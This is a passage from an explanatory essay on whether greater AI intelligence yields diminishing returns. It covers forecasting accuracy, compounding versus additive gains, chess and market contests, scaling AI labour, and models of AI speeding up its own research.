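Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use rules such as salary caps to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, prediction markets improved on always guessing 50% by 0.04 points on the *Brier score*, the average squared error of probability forecasts. On Metaculus, where many questions concern geopolitics, professionals improved on it by 0.13 points. World events are therefore more predictable than the sports results suggest.

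Alexander also estimates how good forecasting could get, on a scale where the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Each row of the table is based on a different assumption about AI's final lead over the best people. The last column shows the average probability that the AI would give to events that happen after a prediction market had given them a 50% chance.

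| AI's lead over the best people is as large as | Highest AI score | Probability given to the event |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| A star forecasting team's lead over professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs' lead over top players, roughly converted | 85 | 62% |

Alexander expects AI to go far beyond people in forecasting, but his rough guess, by analogy, is a gain of only 4 to 12 percentage points over today's markets. He considers even 4 points exciting, because people usually consult a market to learn whether a chance is nearer 55% or 75%.

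Forecasting is therefore the best recent example for supporters of the argument that superhuman intelligence would add little, and mathematics is the worst. Much valuable work involves both testing solutions and predicting outcomes. An engineer can test whether a new battery works, but has to guess how many people will buy it. AI could greatly improve the battery's design while adding very little to the sales forecast.

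### Gains that add and gains that multiply

Even if the gap is small on every task, the total can be large. It depends on how the tasks fit together.

Suppose a company has ten departments that each spend 5% more than necessary. The company as a whole then spends 5% more than necessary. But suppose a project has ten layers of decisions, and each decision makes all the later work 5% more expensive than it had to be. The project then costs

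1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times the optimum. Each decision has a gap of only 5%, but the project has a gap of 63%, or headroom of 39%.

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes this effect in software. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps and who takes twice as long on each step needs four times as long to finish. The article predicts that superhuman AI will make the most difference on complex, difficult and unfamiliar projects, which involve many layers of decisions and have no earlier solution to copy.

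It also gives a puzzle in which a better plan saves most of the work. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles per hour. A fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. Finding the fly's total distance by adding up its shorter and shorter trips requires an infinite series. It is much quicker to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

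Small improvements in reliability can multiply too. If a project has 100 steps and every step has to succeed, then:

- with 99% reliability per step, the project succeeds 37% of the time
- with 99.9% reliability per step, it succeeds 90% of the time

Whether this improvement looks small depends on the scale. Reliability rises by less than one percentage point, but the average number of steps between failures rises from 100 to 1,000. Ord points out that many measures of AI have this problem. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. "Diminishing returns to intelligence" can therefore be true on one reasonable scale and false on another. Delivery costs don't have this problem, because a dollar saved is worth the same to the company whichever route it comes from.

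The multiplication can also fail. If colleagues catch most mistakes, a 100-step project doesn't need 100 perfect steps. Some work also can't be sped up by a cleverer worker. Second Thoughts gives the example of a crane operator, who is limited by the speed of the crane.

Suppose thinking takes 80% of a project's time, and waiting for experiments takes the other 20%. If AI does the thinking s times as fast, the whole project goes

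1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

times as fast. Thinking ten times as fast makes the project 3.6 times as fast, and thinking 100 times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast. The limit is five times, unless the AI also finds a way to need fewer experiments.

### Contests against other planners

In a contest, the reward depends on beating a rival, so someone close to the best possible performance can still lose almost every time.

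Gwern gives an example from chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2,882, while the program Komodo was rated 3,358 in 2016. The rating formula predicts that Komodo would score 94% against him. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game and ignore draws, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

But Carlsen's play may be fairly close to perfect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best programs can now give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. Second Thoughts says that a program that started without its queen could not beat the human champion. A program's advantage is therefore limited, but it is easily enough to win an even game.

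Small gains can also have large effects in business. Gwern argues that a shipping company would gain a major advantage by removing the last 1 to 2% of inefficiency from its planning, because profit margins in the industry are only a few per cent.

*The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* says that someone whose forecasts are consistently a few per cent better than most people's can make billions on the stock market. A trader who staked 8% of their money on each of 1,000 independent even-money bets, with a 54% chance of winning each one, would typically end up with about 25 times as much as they started with. In practice, large bets would move the price and reduce the advantage.

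Some people already claim to have made such profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a developer who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes the claim but notes that the returns could be luck.

However, the trader's winnings come from other traders. Contests therefore show that a slightly better AI could have a large effect on who gets money or power, but not that it would greatly increase total output.

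Gwern also uses evolution to argue that gains in intelligence can have large consequences even when returns diminish. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and each additional neuron probably added less ability than the one before. Yet humans have reshaped the planet and driven many other species to extinction. The comparison is only suggestive, because neuron counts are a crude measure of ability. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, though Gwern notes that their enormous bodies use many of them.

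### More workers instead of cleverer ones

Smith takes Chollet's view seriously but gives three reasons why AI could still bring huge gains in productivity.

Companies can make more AI workers by building more data centres, whereas the number of people depends on birth rates. This could matter even if AI never planned better than a human expert. A shop with one van can't afford to hire an operations researcher. If an AI could do the same job for a few dollars, the shop might get the savings that large companies got years ago.

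Smith's second reason is that AI could help companies learn practical skills that nobody has written down. Chinese refiners, for example, have spent four decades learning small tricks for separating rare earths cheaply. Other refiners could catch up faster if AI analysed data from sensors and workers' smart glasses and suggested many small experiments.

The third reason is more speculative. Language follows patterns that researchers never reduced to simple laws, but AI learned to use them. Smith suggests that economics or plasma physics may have similar "cloud laws", too complicated for people to grasp but regular enough for AI to exploit. If so, groups of people with ordinary computers could not match AI at science, and Chollet would be wrong. So far, language is the main evidence for this idea.

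The first two reasons don't require AI to be much better than people at any single task. AI could therefore transform the economy even if superhuman optimization added little on most tasks.

Smith observes that daily life and productivity have changed surprisingly little even though AI is now smarter than people in many ways. Diminishing returns to intelligence could explain this, but so could slow adoption. Narayanan expects the effects of AI to take decades, partly because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. We therefore can't tell from today's productivity figures what further gains in intelligence would add.

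### Whether AI can speed up AI research

Small gaps in routing are even weaker evidence about AI research. Nobody knows the best possible way to train an AI system, so nobody can measure how far current methods fall short of it. Unlike a shorter delivery route, a better AI system can also help researchers find the next improvement.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, says that the key question is how large the returns are when AI uses its abilities to improve those abilities further. He illustrates the question with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads to k more on average. As a simple version for AI, suppose each improvement makes possible another one k times as large. If k is less than 1, the total is

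1 / (1 − k)

times the first improvement:

- k = 0.5 gives a total of 2
- k = 0.9 gives a total of 10
- k = 0.99 gives a total of 100

If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. So returns that diminish at every step can add up to a little or a lot, and a small difference in k can change the total enormously.

One of the possibilities Yudkowsky describes is an "intelligence fizzle", in which researchers have already found the easy ideas, so each further gain takes exponentially more computing power and progress soon stalls. The travelling salesman results look similar, with each tenfold increase in computing time shortening the tour by less than the last. But those tours were approaching the shortest possible length, and AI research may be far from its own limit.

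Yudkowsky argues for an "intelligence explosion" by pointing to human evolution, which did not need exponentially more selection for each substantial gain in ability. AI could also improve its own hardware and basic algorithms, which people have never been able to do with their brains. The evidence from evolution is also indirect, since evolution and AI research work very differently.

Progress in AI must eventually run into limits. Ord lists several, including energy, chip technology, the type of algorithm and the available training data. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict everything in a chaotic system. Progress could stop at one of these limits far above the human level, or it could stall much earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started the process.

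Ord also expects a limit on how quickly each round of improvement can happen. In a model from 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI doing the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which means speed would be infinite after four years.

Growth can't be infinite if every round takes some minimum time, for example to make chips or train a model, but the speed-up can still be enormous. If the minimum is one month, speed doubles six times in the first four years, so computers become 64 times as fast. Their speed then doubles every month until they approach some other limit.

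Ord shows that, without strong assumptions, returns measured over a limited range can't prove or rule out an intelligence explosion, because stronger returns later could make up for weak ones now. This limit applies even to measurements of AI research itself, and routing benchmarks are much less direct evidence.

AI could have a large effect without an intelligence explosion. If AI made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as people alone would have made in a decade.
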